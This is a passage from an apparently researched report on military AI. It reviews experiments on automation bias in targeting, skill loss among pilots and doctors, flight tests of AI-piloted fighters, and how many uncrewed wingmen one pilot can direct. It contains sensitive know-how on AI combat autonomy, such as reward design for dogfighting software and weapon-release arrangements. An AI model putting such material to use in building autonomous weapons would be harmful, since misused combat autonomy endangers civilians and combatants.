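Two Israeli experiments came closer to the work of a targeting cell. They are reported in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky, which appeared online in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July. According to its abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, the experiments tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel with a close replica of a real targeting system. In the project's outline, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, the question is whether decision-makers would defer to AI because it seems objective, or prefer human analysts because of AI's limitations and gaps in accountability.

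*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants approved strikes more readily when intelligence officers had supplied the information than when software had, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

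The result counts against the common claim that soldiers will approve whatever a computer recommends. However, comparing two sources of advice only shows which one people trust more. People could trust software less than an intelligence officer and still approve many of the software's mistakes. A direct test would have to include wrong recommendations that a careful reader could have caught.

Reluctance to strike on a machine's recommendation may also be prudent. If the officers thought the software was less reliable than an analyst, or that its errors were harder to detect, they had reason to hold it to a higher standard when more civilians were at risk. The detail that closed the gap would have improved their decisions only if it helped them tell good recommendations from bad ones. If it merely reassured them, they would have approved more of both. The abstract reports "more thoughtful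 evaluations", which suggests that the detail helped them tell the difference at least to some extent.

Other experiments have found that people trust machine advice too much. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, published in 2024, reports two simulations in which participants identified targets and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. The robot's advice reduced their accuracy by about 20 per cent. Participants were less willing to change "civilian ally" to "enemy" than the reverse. They were more willing to change answers that had initially been wrong, and they also felt less confident about those answers.

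These findings may be compatible with the Israeli ones. People seem to defer to a machine when they are unsure what they are seeing, and to hesitate when following its advice would mean killing a civilian. If so, automation bias would be more common among operators who classify blurred images all night than among officers who approve strikes. But the classifications determine what the officers see, and an officer who distrusts the software's final recommendation may not know that a tired analyst accepted the software's label for a truck.

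### Experts and tired operators

Professional training does not remove the problem. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial in which a language model's wrong advice distorted the diagnoses of physicians, who know far more about diagnosis than the public knows about aircraft. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) considers the design of the software and the procedures around it as well as training.

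*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 experiment on detecting undersea threats, found that fatigue did not change how much participants used a system that pointed out possible targets. The system did not improve detection when they were alert, but detection with it did not decline when they were tired. Fatigue did make them more confident in their false alarms, which is a problem for any procedure that relies on operators to say when they are unsure.

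### Senior officers' trust in AI

Surveys can reach officers who seldom take part in laboratory experiments. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed students at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were officers with long careers. Each student read nine descriptions of a new AI system that the Army was using in a large war, and rated how much they trusted it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features across the descriptions to estimate each feature's separate effect on trust.

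Officers' trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It averaged 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person and 0.59 for fully autonomous ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 for the systems that killed the most civilians. Officers trusted systems under international regulation more than unregulated ones, but whether China or France had adopted the same technology made little difference. One officer wrote that they would "never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

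These officers did not trust AI indiscriminately. Lushenko cites a 2025 study that found senior British officers relied on broadly similar considerations. He presents the survey as evidence about strategic decisions, but its scenarios described a battlefield technology and told officers how many people it had killed. An officer who receives a recommended plan has no such figure, because nobody has carried out the plan yet.

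Stated trust does not predict what officers will approve, either. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers can approve AI-enhanced weapons without trusting them. Commanders may also have reasons to follow software they privately doubt. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know?* argues that the legal and career consequences of a wrong choice push them further towards deference. The cadets who rejected an algorithm's advice did so in a 12-minute survey, where a wrong choice had no such consequences.

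## Studies of skill loss and reduced awareness

Brittain-Hale and Soldaat predict that officers who defer to software will lose the quick insight that command requires, or never acquire it. Skills fade over months or years, so a 12-minute survey of how people treat a machine's advice cannot measure the loss. The best evidence comes from tests of airline pilots and doctors with the automation switched off.

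### Why monitoring makes takeover harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained how automating part of a job can make the rest harder for the person doing it. Her main examples were industrial plants, whose designers automated what they could and left an operator to watch the machine and take over when it failed.

An operator who only monitors an automated process gets less practice, and his fine control and timing suffer most. An operator who used to move the process smoothly to a new setting may now overshoot and make it oscillate around the target. He then struggles to tell whether a fault or his own corrections are causing the oscillation. His knowledge fades too, because people find it hard to recall what they seldom use, and they learn how a process behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result.

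The operator also notices less. Even highly motivated people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. When an alarm sounds, the operator therefore lacks an up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build up that picture. The operator of an automated plant usually has to take over when something has gone wrong, so he needs more skill than usual at that moment.

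Suppose a targeting cell makes 20 estimates of civilian casualties a month. If software takes over the 19 routine ones and leaves an officer the one it cannot handle, she gets a twentieth of the practice, and only on hard cases.

Bainbridge worried that the first people to monitor automated plants relied on skills from their years of manual work, and that their successors would not have those skills. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the point to current AI agents, whose users may never develop the skills needed to take over.

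Reduced awareness can set in much faster than skill loss. Psychologists use "situation awareness" for knowing what is going on around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995), in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice in a specialised field. When the system failed, people with low situation awareness took longer to make decisions. How much awareness they lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while using the system. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information. This form of erosion could affect an officer on her first day with new software, while all her skills were intact.

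### Airline pilots

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots for about five hours, mostly in a simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. Only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that tells the pilot how to steer) switched off, but the pilots could still fly the aircraft by hand reasonably well.

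The pilots did much worse at the thinking that goes with manual flight. The researchers had them navigate by radio beacons without the flight computer, which none of them practised. All but one tuned the equipment correctly, so they had not forgotten how to use it. But seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

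The researchers also disabled the system that warns crews of instrument faults and gave the pilot's altimeter a false reading. All 16 pilots said something was wrong. Five did not check the other altimeters, which still worked, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times.

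Pilots reported thinking about something other than the flight 20 per cent of the time when the computer was navigating and 5 per cent when it was not. Those whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing and so had lost the habit of navigating. But the study included only 16 pilots, and less capable pilots may be more easily distracted.

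The experiment found weak skills but did not directly show that they had declined, because nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier. Casner and colleagues cite an older study that provides some of the missing evidence. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills held up, but their memory for procedures and related thinking skills had deteriorated significantly.

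Pilots' hand-flying skills sometimes decline. In *Diminishing Skills?* (2010), Gillen had 30 airline pilots fly five basic instrument manoeuvres without automation, and their performance fell below the standard for an airline transport pilot's certificate. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected pilots on a manual landing approach. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

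Ebbatson (2009), in *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, found much the same in a Boeing 737 simulator. Total flying hours did not predict performance. Pilots who had flown more manual approaches in the previous month held a steadier airspeed (a correlation of 0.44 after allowing for total hours). Recent practice therefore accounted for about 19 per cent of the remaining variation. Some of that may be because pilots who are good at hand-flying do it more often. This is less likely to explain the long-haul comparison, since an airline's routes largely determine how often its pilots land.

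### Doctors who used AI to find growths

The most discussed evidence on AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software to highlight suspicious growths. They compared 1,443 colonoscopies performed without the software, some in the three months before its introduction and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the earlier procedures and 22.4 per cent of the later ones.

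The patients in the later period were slightly younger and included more men. The fall persisted after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent searching, which strongly affects how much doctors find.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures showed no significant decline, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure barely changed, which supports the argument. But the average number of all adenomas fell by 20 per cent, from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main result. The fall was not statistically significant because the counts varied so much between patients.

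A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no loss of skill. The trial followed 13 doctors over 5,013 procedures, before they had the software, while they used it and after it was removed, and counted the procedures in which a doctor found a growth at least 5 millimetres across.

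| Unassisted detection rate | Before using AI | After using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (growths of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors (growths of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 36.3% |

The Norwegian design is stronger because it followed the same doctors through planned stages. It does not rule out a loss among the experienced doctors, because the margin of error for their later detection rate runs from about 23 per cent, a fall, to about 31 per cent, a rise. The software had not improved their detection rate while they used it, so they may have paid it little attention and had little to lose when it was withdrawn. The inexperienced doctors found more with the software, but their apparent gain afterwards almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which doctors had performed the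 procedures, since some did only a few in the last stage. Together, the two studies leave it uncertain whether a few months of AI use makes doctors worse at searching unaided.

### Reasoning with language models

Cognitive offloading means handing mental work to something outside one's head, such as a notebook or a chatbot. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and some of the participants had a GPT-5 assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning. On three final problems, people who had used it solved 57 per cent, against 74 per cent for those who had never had it.

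Part of that gap came from a flaw in the screening. The researchers excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three practice problems, but weak participants with the assistant could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment screened people before anyone had help, and the gap shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71 against 77 per cent). People who had used AI also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could have been due to chance.

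The results varied with how people said they had used the assistant:

| Second experiment | Share of AI group | Final problems solved | Final problems skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly asked for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| Asked for hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Did not use it | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Never had access | – | 77% | 7% |

This pattern is consistent with copying answers causing the harm, but participants chose how to use the assistant. The people who ignored it did better than those who never had it, which suggests that they were more able or determined to begin with, although the groups had scored similarly on an easy pretest.

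Fifteen minutes with a chatbot is also unlikely to destroy a skill that adults learned at school. The participants who used it had probably missed a warm-up that the others got, or had lost patience with working unaided. The experiments are better evidence about learning and persistence than about whether experts lose their skills.

Zhou cites a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues that measured mental effort directly by recording brain activity. People who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less engagement than people who wrote without AI. But a labour-saving tool should reduce effort, so the recordings alone do not show that its users would write worse without it.

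### How far this applies to military work

There is little direct evidence from air forces. No public study appears to have tested pilots, battle managers or intelligence analysts before and after they came to rely on AI, though air forces may hold such results in restricted training records. Kahn and colleagues measured whether West Point cadets accepted advice, but did not test whether they had lost a skill. American fighter pilots lost skill in air combat before Vietnam, but mainly because their service gave them little practice.

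The airline results should carry over well to crews of military transports and tankers, whose work is similar. They may also apply to battle managers, who must track where aircraft are, work out what comes next and notice when two displays disagree. Casner's pilots had trouble with skills close to these. But a battle manager in a busy sector stays more involved than a pilot on a ten-hour flight, and may lose less skill.

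Colonoscopy resembles searching drone video for vehicles, because in both a person scans moving images for small objects while software marks some of them. But no one hides growths on purpose, and laboratory tests later show whether a doctor was right about one, while a video analyst may never learn what was under a tarpaulin. The fraction experiments are most relevant to a new officer who learns to estimate civilian harm with software that supplies the figure.

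Every test in these studies had a right answer, such as an assigned altitude, an adenoma or a fraction, so none of them measured judgment in the sense of deciding what matters. A decision about whether stopping the truck justifies endangering four people can't be scored that way, and an air force would therefore find it much harder to detect a decline in the ability to make it. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat's prediction about commanders' insight is therefore plausible, but nobody has tested it directly.

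### What slows the loss

Recent practice without the aid is the best-supported protection against skill loss, though most of the evidence compares pilots who happened to practise different amounts. Bainbridge suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. Haslbeck and Hoermann recommend moving long-haul pilots to short-haul routes more often. An air force could similarly rotate officers through a cell that makes estimates by hand.

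The practice has to be varied. In Casner's study, pilots who had rehearsed instrument faults in training handled unexpected ones no better than the other pilots did, perhaps because airlines rehearse the same few failures. Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies, since nobody can simulate an unknown fault. She thought the most reliable systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

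Organisations can also discourage practice without meaning to. According to Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025), airline pilots avoid hand-flying because a small deviation may trigger an alert in the airline's flight-data monitoring. Most of the pilots surveyed also thought simulator training alone was not enough. A targeting officer whose superiors time every decision would have a similar reason to leave the software on.

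Another proposal is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice, so that they keep doing the work. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that researchers study such "cognitive forcing" methods. Whether these methods preserve skill over months is untested. They also take time. Bainbridge describes a 1980 study in which computer advice made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then also had to check the computer.

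In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) tested two remedies on 704 people who practised fractions with an AI assistant. One group saw regular feedback on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback cut the odds of asking for a full answer by about half and raised the odds of success on a later unaided test by about 50 per cent. Another group earned 10 points for a correct answer reached without AI or with only general guidance, but one point if they had asked for the solution. This reward had no detectable effect. An operations centre could easily show officers how often they had accepted a recommendation without opening the imagery, but the experiment does not establish whether that would work on experts under pressure.

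### Skills that may be safe to drop

Maier and colleagues also point out that offloading can free attention for other work, so it is not inherently harmful. Kahn (2025) gives a military example in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the flight computer sets the climb more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch.

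*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) considers a harder case, in which people always delegate the same narrow task and eventually cannot do it. The paper identifies no sure way to prevent this, because the systems that free the most attention are often the ones worth using first. But it suggests that people could exchange technical skill for better judgment. Whether this happens depends on how they use the time they save. Cockpit automation was supposed to let pilots concentrate on the progress of the flight, but the minds of some of Casner's pilots wandered.

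Whether a skill is worth keeping depends partly on how often the machine fails. Let *f* be the chance that it fails when a crew needs it, *g* the amount by which practice raises the crew's chance of coping, and *H* the harm if the crew does not cope. Practice is worthwhile if *fgH* exceeds its cost. Suppose a navigation system fails on one flight in 1,000 in peacetime but on one in five against an enemy who jams it. Practice is then 200 times as valuable in the war, although it would look wasteful in a peacetime budget.

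Skills are also harder to separate than this calculation implies. Casner's pilots could still work the radio beacon equipment, a skill an airline might reasonably decide they no longer need. But they had trouble keeping track of where they were, which they would need to do after almost any failure. Dropping the skill of estimating civilian harm by hand would be unwise for a similar reason, because an officer needs it when the network is down and also to recognise a wrong figure when the network is up.

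## Flight tests of AI pilots and uncrewed wingmen

Airline pilots who let a computer navigate can struggle to resume navigating themselves. Since December 2022, software has flown real fighters through mock combat, with test pilots aboard in case it failed. In these tests the software has decided how to manoeuvre, while people have still made most decisions about whom to fight and whether to fire.

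### How software learns to dogfight

An AI pilot learns mainly through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. In a simulator, the software observes the situation, moves the controls and receives a score, called a reward. Over many simulated fights, it shifts towards the actions that earn higher rewards. The simulator runs faster than real time, and crashes do no damage.

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that Lockheed Martin built to fly a simulated F-16 in a dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft that can see each other. The program moved the rudder, throttle and other main controls 50 times a second. The simulator gave the program its own position, speed and fuel, and also the opponent's position, speed and orientation without the errors of a real sensor, so the program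 never had to find or identify its opponent.

It did not decide when to shoot either, because the simulator counted damage whenever the opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a two-degree-wide cone in front of the aircraft's nose. At a distance of *d* feet, the damage per second was (3,000 − *d*)/2,500, so a target at 500 feet took damage twice as fast as one at 1,750 feet. An aircraft lost when its health reached zero or when it flew below 1,000 feet.

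An untrained program would rarely get an opponent into that cone by chance, so the engineers added smaller rewards for useful steps, such as getting behind the opponent, and penalties for flying too low. They trained three separate programs. One manoeuvred for a secure position behind the opponent, and two went for shots, one of them accepting more danger to do more damage. A fourth program chose among the three 10 times a second. The software thus chose how much risk to take at each moment, but engineers advised by fighter pilots had already set how much danger a given amount of damage was worth.

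Each of the three programs took up to a month to train. The team then found that the same software could win a fight on one type of graphics processor and lose the identical fight on another. The two chips' outputs differed by about a millionth, and the difference grew as the program acted on those outputs 50 times a second. The team solved the problem by dropping the later decimal places. The episode shows that a program tested on one computer may not fly the same way on another.

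### The AlphaDogfight Trials

Lockheed's program was one of eight entries in a contest that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held to test whether AI could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives the organisers' account. In the final, in August 2020, a program from Heron Systems, a small company, beat Lockheed's by 16 kills to 4. It then won 5–0 against a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, who flew in a virtual-reality headset.

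Heron's program won mostly by shooting accurately at the merge, when two fighters first meet. In the fifth fight the pilot survived the early passes by turning sharply out of the plane of the fight, but still lost. Lockheed's program also beat a graduate of the course 5–0.

The organisers tried to show the pilot the same information the software received, but he had to read it from symbols in a headset, while the software got it as exact numbers. DeMay and colleagues concede that such perfect information was unrealistic. The precision probably mattered most for the shots that decided the match. At 1,000 feet the edge of the cone is only about 17 feet from its centre, so an error of that size in the opponent's position could turn a hit into a miss. The trials are good evidence that software can out-fly and out-aim an expert when it is given the exact position of everything.

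### The X-62A

DARPA next moved its software into the X-62A, a modified F-16 at the Air Force Test Pilot School in California. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) dates the first flights to early December 2022. By September 2023 the aircraft had made 21 test flights. Engineers reprogrammed the software almost daily and changed more than 100,000 lines of code, according to The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

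In September 2023 the X-62A flew against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks once they trusted the software to fly safely. Defense News (2024) reported that the jets flew at up to 1,200 miles an hour and came within 2,000 feet of each other, sometimes nose to nose. Two pilots aboard the X-62A monitored it and switched between AI programs, but never had to take over.

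That record is encouraging but short. The software kept changing, so each version flew far fewer than 21 flights. Even if one version had flown all 21 without a takeover, the true rate could still be about one takeover in every eight flights. The safety pilots also had little time to act, because two jets closing at 1,200 miles an hour cover 2,000 feet in just over a second.

The flights show that learned software can fly a real fighter aggressively without a collision. No tally of wins and losses against the crewed F-16 appears to be public, so the flights do not show that the software could repeat its 5–0 result outside the simulator.

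In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the front seat of the X-62A while it pursued a crewed jet at more than 550 miles an hour. He would later argue for letting machines decide once they outperform people. *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride* (Copp, 2024) reported that the Air Force was then planning a fleet of more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, with the first operating by 2028. The flight publicly showed Kendall's confidence but added only one sortie to the testing.

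### Ordinary F-16s and longer ranges

The X-62A is a unique research aircraft, but the Air Force and DARPA have now modified six standard F-16s to carry AI pilots at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, under the VENOM programme. The jets flew with their new equipment in June 2026, and an AI program took control in flight in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. Stars and Stripes (2026) reported that a human pilot handled the take-off and stood ready to intervene. DARPA (2026) describes a cockpit switch that passes control between pilot and software, and calls the arrangement "human-on-the-loop".

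The equipment lets the software control thrust and the surfaces that steer the aircraft. Engineers also have to limit the software's commands, because a program designed only to win could order a turn that breaks the jet or injures the person inside. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *VENOM F-16s Getting Closer to First Flight* describes limits for both the aircraft and the person, but an uncrewed jet would need only those that protect the aircraft.

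The larger step is from dogfights to combat beyond visual range, in which pilots fire missiles at aircraft they can detect only with sensors. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) calls this the main type of air combat today and identifies when to use radar and when to fire as critical decisions. F-4 crews over Vietnam found it hard to judge when to fire the Sparrow missile.

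The U.S. Air Force's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* reports that simulations for the Eglin programme already include fights at both ranges, with up to two aircraft on each side. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* reported that AI was routinely flying mock dogfights by September 2026 and that DARPA's next goal was longer-range combat. James Valpiani, the general who ran DARPA's side of the work until July, said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI will perform in the confusion of war and how far people can trust it there.

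A European test had already covered longer ranges. In mid-2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab let software from the German company Helsing fly a Gripen E fighter in simulated combat beyond visual range. The software manoeuvred the jet and told the pilot aboard when to fire. The pilot still controlled the trigger, but a pilot who fires whenever cued decides very little, because the software has already made the judgment about timing that the survey identifies as critical.

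### Uncrewed wingmen

The Air Force wants this software mainly for its collaborative combat aircraft. The first two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, both first flew in 2025. A first flight shows that an aircraft and its basic controls work, but not how well a pilot could direct several of them in a fight.

The person in charge can fly in an aircraft other than the nearest fighter. The War Zone describes a Lockheed trial in which a controller in one training jet ordered two others, flown by AI, to engage simulated enemy fighters. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28 Ghost Bat, an uncrewed jet made by Boeing, destroyed a target drone with a real missile. A crewed fighter helped track the target, and the crew of a radar aircraft authorised the shot.

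| Test | What software decided | What people decided | Weapon release |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaDogfight, 2020 | Manoeuvre and choice of tactic | Rules of the fight and rewards | No decision to fire, because the simulator counted damage automatically |
| X-62A, from 2022 | Manoeuvre | Which program flew and when to take over | Simulated |
| Gripen E, 2025 | Manoeuvre and when to recommend a shot | Whether to leave the software in control | Simulated, with the pilot acting on the software's cue |
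| Lockheed's training jets | Flying in response to orders | When to engage | Simulated enemy |
| MQ-28, 2025 | Moving into position | Whether to attack | Real missile, authorised by a person |
| Eglin F-16s, 2026 | Control of the aircraft in flight | Take-off and when to switch control | None reported in the first AI flights |

In Aerospace America, analyst Lee, F-16 pilot Breau and computer scientist Erhardt expect commanders to adjust how much freedom a wingman has. A jet used only for surveillance might need a person monitoring it, while one carrying air-to-air missiles would need a person to approve each launch. Their forecast is plausible, but Directive 3000.09 would let the Pentagon approve a jet that fires on its own.

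### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

A pilot directing several uncrewed jets gives each one an order, such as to search an area or attack a radar, and its software works out the route and the turns, because she cannot steer them all by hand while flying her own. The number she can direct therefore depends on how long each jet can operate without her help and how much of her time it takes when it needs help.

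Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, gave the number its name in their work on robots. The usual estimate, which Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, discuss, is

*N* = *T*/*A* + 1.

*T* is the time an aircraft can be left alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and *A* is the time a pilot must spend to bring it back up. Suppose *T* is 120 seconds and *A* is 20. After the pilot deals with one aircraft, she has 120 seconds before it needs her again, which is long enough to deal with six others, so she can direct seven in total.

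The pilot could handle at most seven uncrewed wingmen, and only if she gave them all her time. If flying and defending her own jet takes half her time, she has 70 seconds of each 140-second cycle left for the wingmen, which is enough for three.

Cummings and Mitchell add that an estimate must also include the time aircraft spend waiting. Corbin, Kunzi and Yue (2009), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAV’s*, list three kinds of wait: while the operator understands and solves a problem, while she is busy with other aircraft, and while she has yet to respond to a new situation. Adding these delays to the attention time accounts for them roughly. Surprises also shorten how long an aircraft can be left alone, since an order that would have lasted two minutes may be out of date after one.

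| Conditions | Left alone | Attention and delay | Aircraft per pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything goes to plan | 120 s | 20 s | 7 |
| Ten seconds to notice each problem | 120 s | 30 s | 5 |
| Surprises halve the time alone | 60 s | 20 s | 4 |
| Both | 60 s | 30 s | 3 |

These figures still hold only if the aircraft need help one at a time. In combat they may all need it at once. Suppose an enemy missile battery switches on, all seven jets need new orders, and each can wait 30 seconds before it is in serious danger. The pilot turns to the first immediately and to the second after 20 seconds, but she would not reach the third until 40 seconds, which is too late. She can direct only two aircraft in time, and the other five must follow orders given in advance, act autonomously or be lost.

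The size of the formation therefore affects whether the pilot or software makes the decisions. If an air force gives a pilot seven wingmen because she can manage seven on a quiet day, but she can manage only two when the danger is greatest, it has left the other five to software at that point, perhaps without intending to. It could avoid some of this by giving her fewer aircraft or by having wingmen retreat when they receive no order.

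The number of jets a pilot can direct also depends on how long she thinks they can fly unaided. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can work unaided from the time its operator thinks it can, and finds that this distinction gives more accurate predictions of how many robots an operator can direct than earlier models, which tend to overestimate the number. If the pilot's jets could manage for 120 seconds but she checks each after 40, she can direct three instead of seven. If she thinks they could manage for 240 seconds, she might take on 13 and leave each unattended for two minutes too long.

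### Trust and workload

DARPA has tried to measure that trust in flight. Test pilots flew in two-seat L-29 training jets at the University of Iowa and focused on managing a wider battle while an AI program was meant to handle the dogfight. DARPA says cockpit sensors recorded the pilots' physical responses for signs that they trusted or distrusted the program. A pilot who keeps glancing up to check the software probably trusts it less than one who doesn't. But the measurements alone cannot show whether she trusts it too much or too little, because that also depends on how good the software is.

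Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, later tested a system that helped pilots divide their attention between combat tasks and the aircraft. Pilots did the tasks during live manoeuvres, with and without the system. With it, they did the tasks better, reported more trust and had a lower mental workload. However, the AI's control of the aircraft was only simulated. Higher trust could be an improvement or a danger, depending on how reliable the software is.

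The most relevant test of wingmen took place in an F-16 simulator. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) had 28 people, half of them military pilots, direct four uncrewed jets from a tablet in the cockpit. In each mission, participants had to tell real air defence sites from decoys and destroy the real ones. The software combined the jets' sensor readings into a confidence score, and participants were to treat any score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack. They could check the score against the individual readings. In some missions the researchers made the scores misleading.

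Average trust in the software, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.8 in missions where its advice was good or started well, and 2.4 where it was bad or started badly. Participants followed bad advice less often, but they also identified fewer sites correctly, so their distrust did not make up for the loss of good information.

Participants also appeared to keep their first impressions of the advice. Their trust did not change significantly when its accuracy changed partway through a mission, even though they learned after each decision whether they had been right. In a war, a pilot may never learn that, so she might take even longer to notice that the software has begun to fail. With 28 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a moderate change. The paper's text is also inconsistent with its design table about when the advice was good in two of the four missions, which makes both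 results less certain.

The findings on workload were weak. In half the missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them. Participants who reported more strain in one of those missions did worse, but the other missions showed no clear relationship, and Scielzo and Lin suspect that the boats were not demanding enough. The experiment did not compare one wingman with two or four, so it cannot test the formula. CAE, a company that sells military training, conducted the study.

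Kendall says in *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations* (Stassis, 2026) that operators have to build up a basis for trust over time, and he expects simulation and exercises to provide it. Whether the result is sound trust or complacency will depend partly on whether the exercises include failures, because a pilot who practises for a year with wingmen that always work will learn to stop monitoring them.

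### What winning a dogfight leaves open

Dogfighting suits software because the goal is clear, the rules are fixed and a simulator can score thousands of attempts. Quick, exact control decides the outcome, and software is quicker than people. The defenders of automation have a strong case here. If a machine turns and aims better than a pilot, letting it make those decisions removes little judgment from the mission, except when the machine fails and the pilot needs the skill herself.

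Every simulated dogfight began after someone had decided to fight. Suppose a pilot and two uncrewed wingmen are protecting a tanker when an unidentified aircraft appears 60 miles away. It may be an enemy fighter, an airliner off its route or a decoy meant to draw the escorts away. The pilot has to decide whether to investigate, how long to wait before treating the aircraft as hostile, and whether to risk a wingman or the tanker. Dogfight training doesn't teach a program to make these choices, because it never rewards the program for leaving an aircraft alone.

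Engineers could write such a reward, but they would have to state in advance how many wingmen the tanker is worth and how certain the software must be before it shoots at something that might be an airliner. Lockheed's team made a small choice of that kind when it decided how much weight to give damage relative to danger, and it could check the result by counting wins. A useful test of mission judgment would include friendly and civilian aircraft, false sensor readings and the option of going home. Its scoring would depend on what the commander wanted from the mission, and two good commanders might score the same flight differently.

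## Experiments with AI-generated air battle plans

Before pilots attack a target, somebody has to choose which aircraft and weapons to send. In the U.S. Air Force, air battle managers do much of this work, making decisions minute by minute during a mission (Paulson, *Air Battle Managers*). One task may require weapons on two different aircraft, an intelligence aircraft in support and a data link to connect them. In DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025), Captain Steven Mohan, a battle manager, described putting such a package together as very slow.

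In 2022 Colonel Jonathan Zall developed a model that splits military command into 52 separate decisions, 13 of them in battle management, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force putting AI-based model for battle management decisions through its paces*. In experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), the Air Force then began testing software on these decisions one at a time. DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series* (2025) describes the procedure. Battle managers first work through a simulated scenario with their usual tools while software developers watch. The developers then spend about two weeks writing programs to help, and the battle managers try them in similar scenarios.

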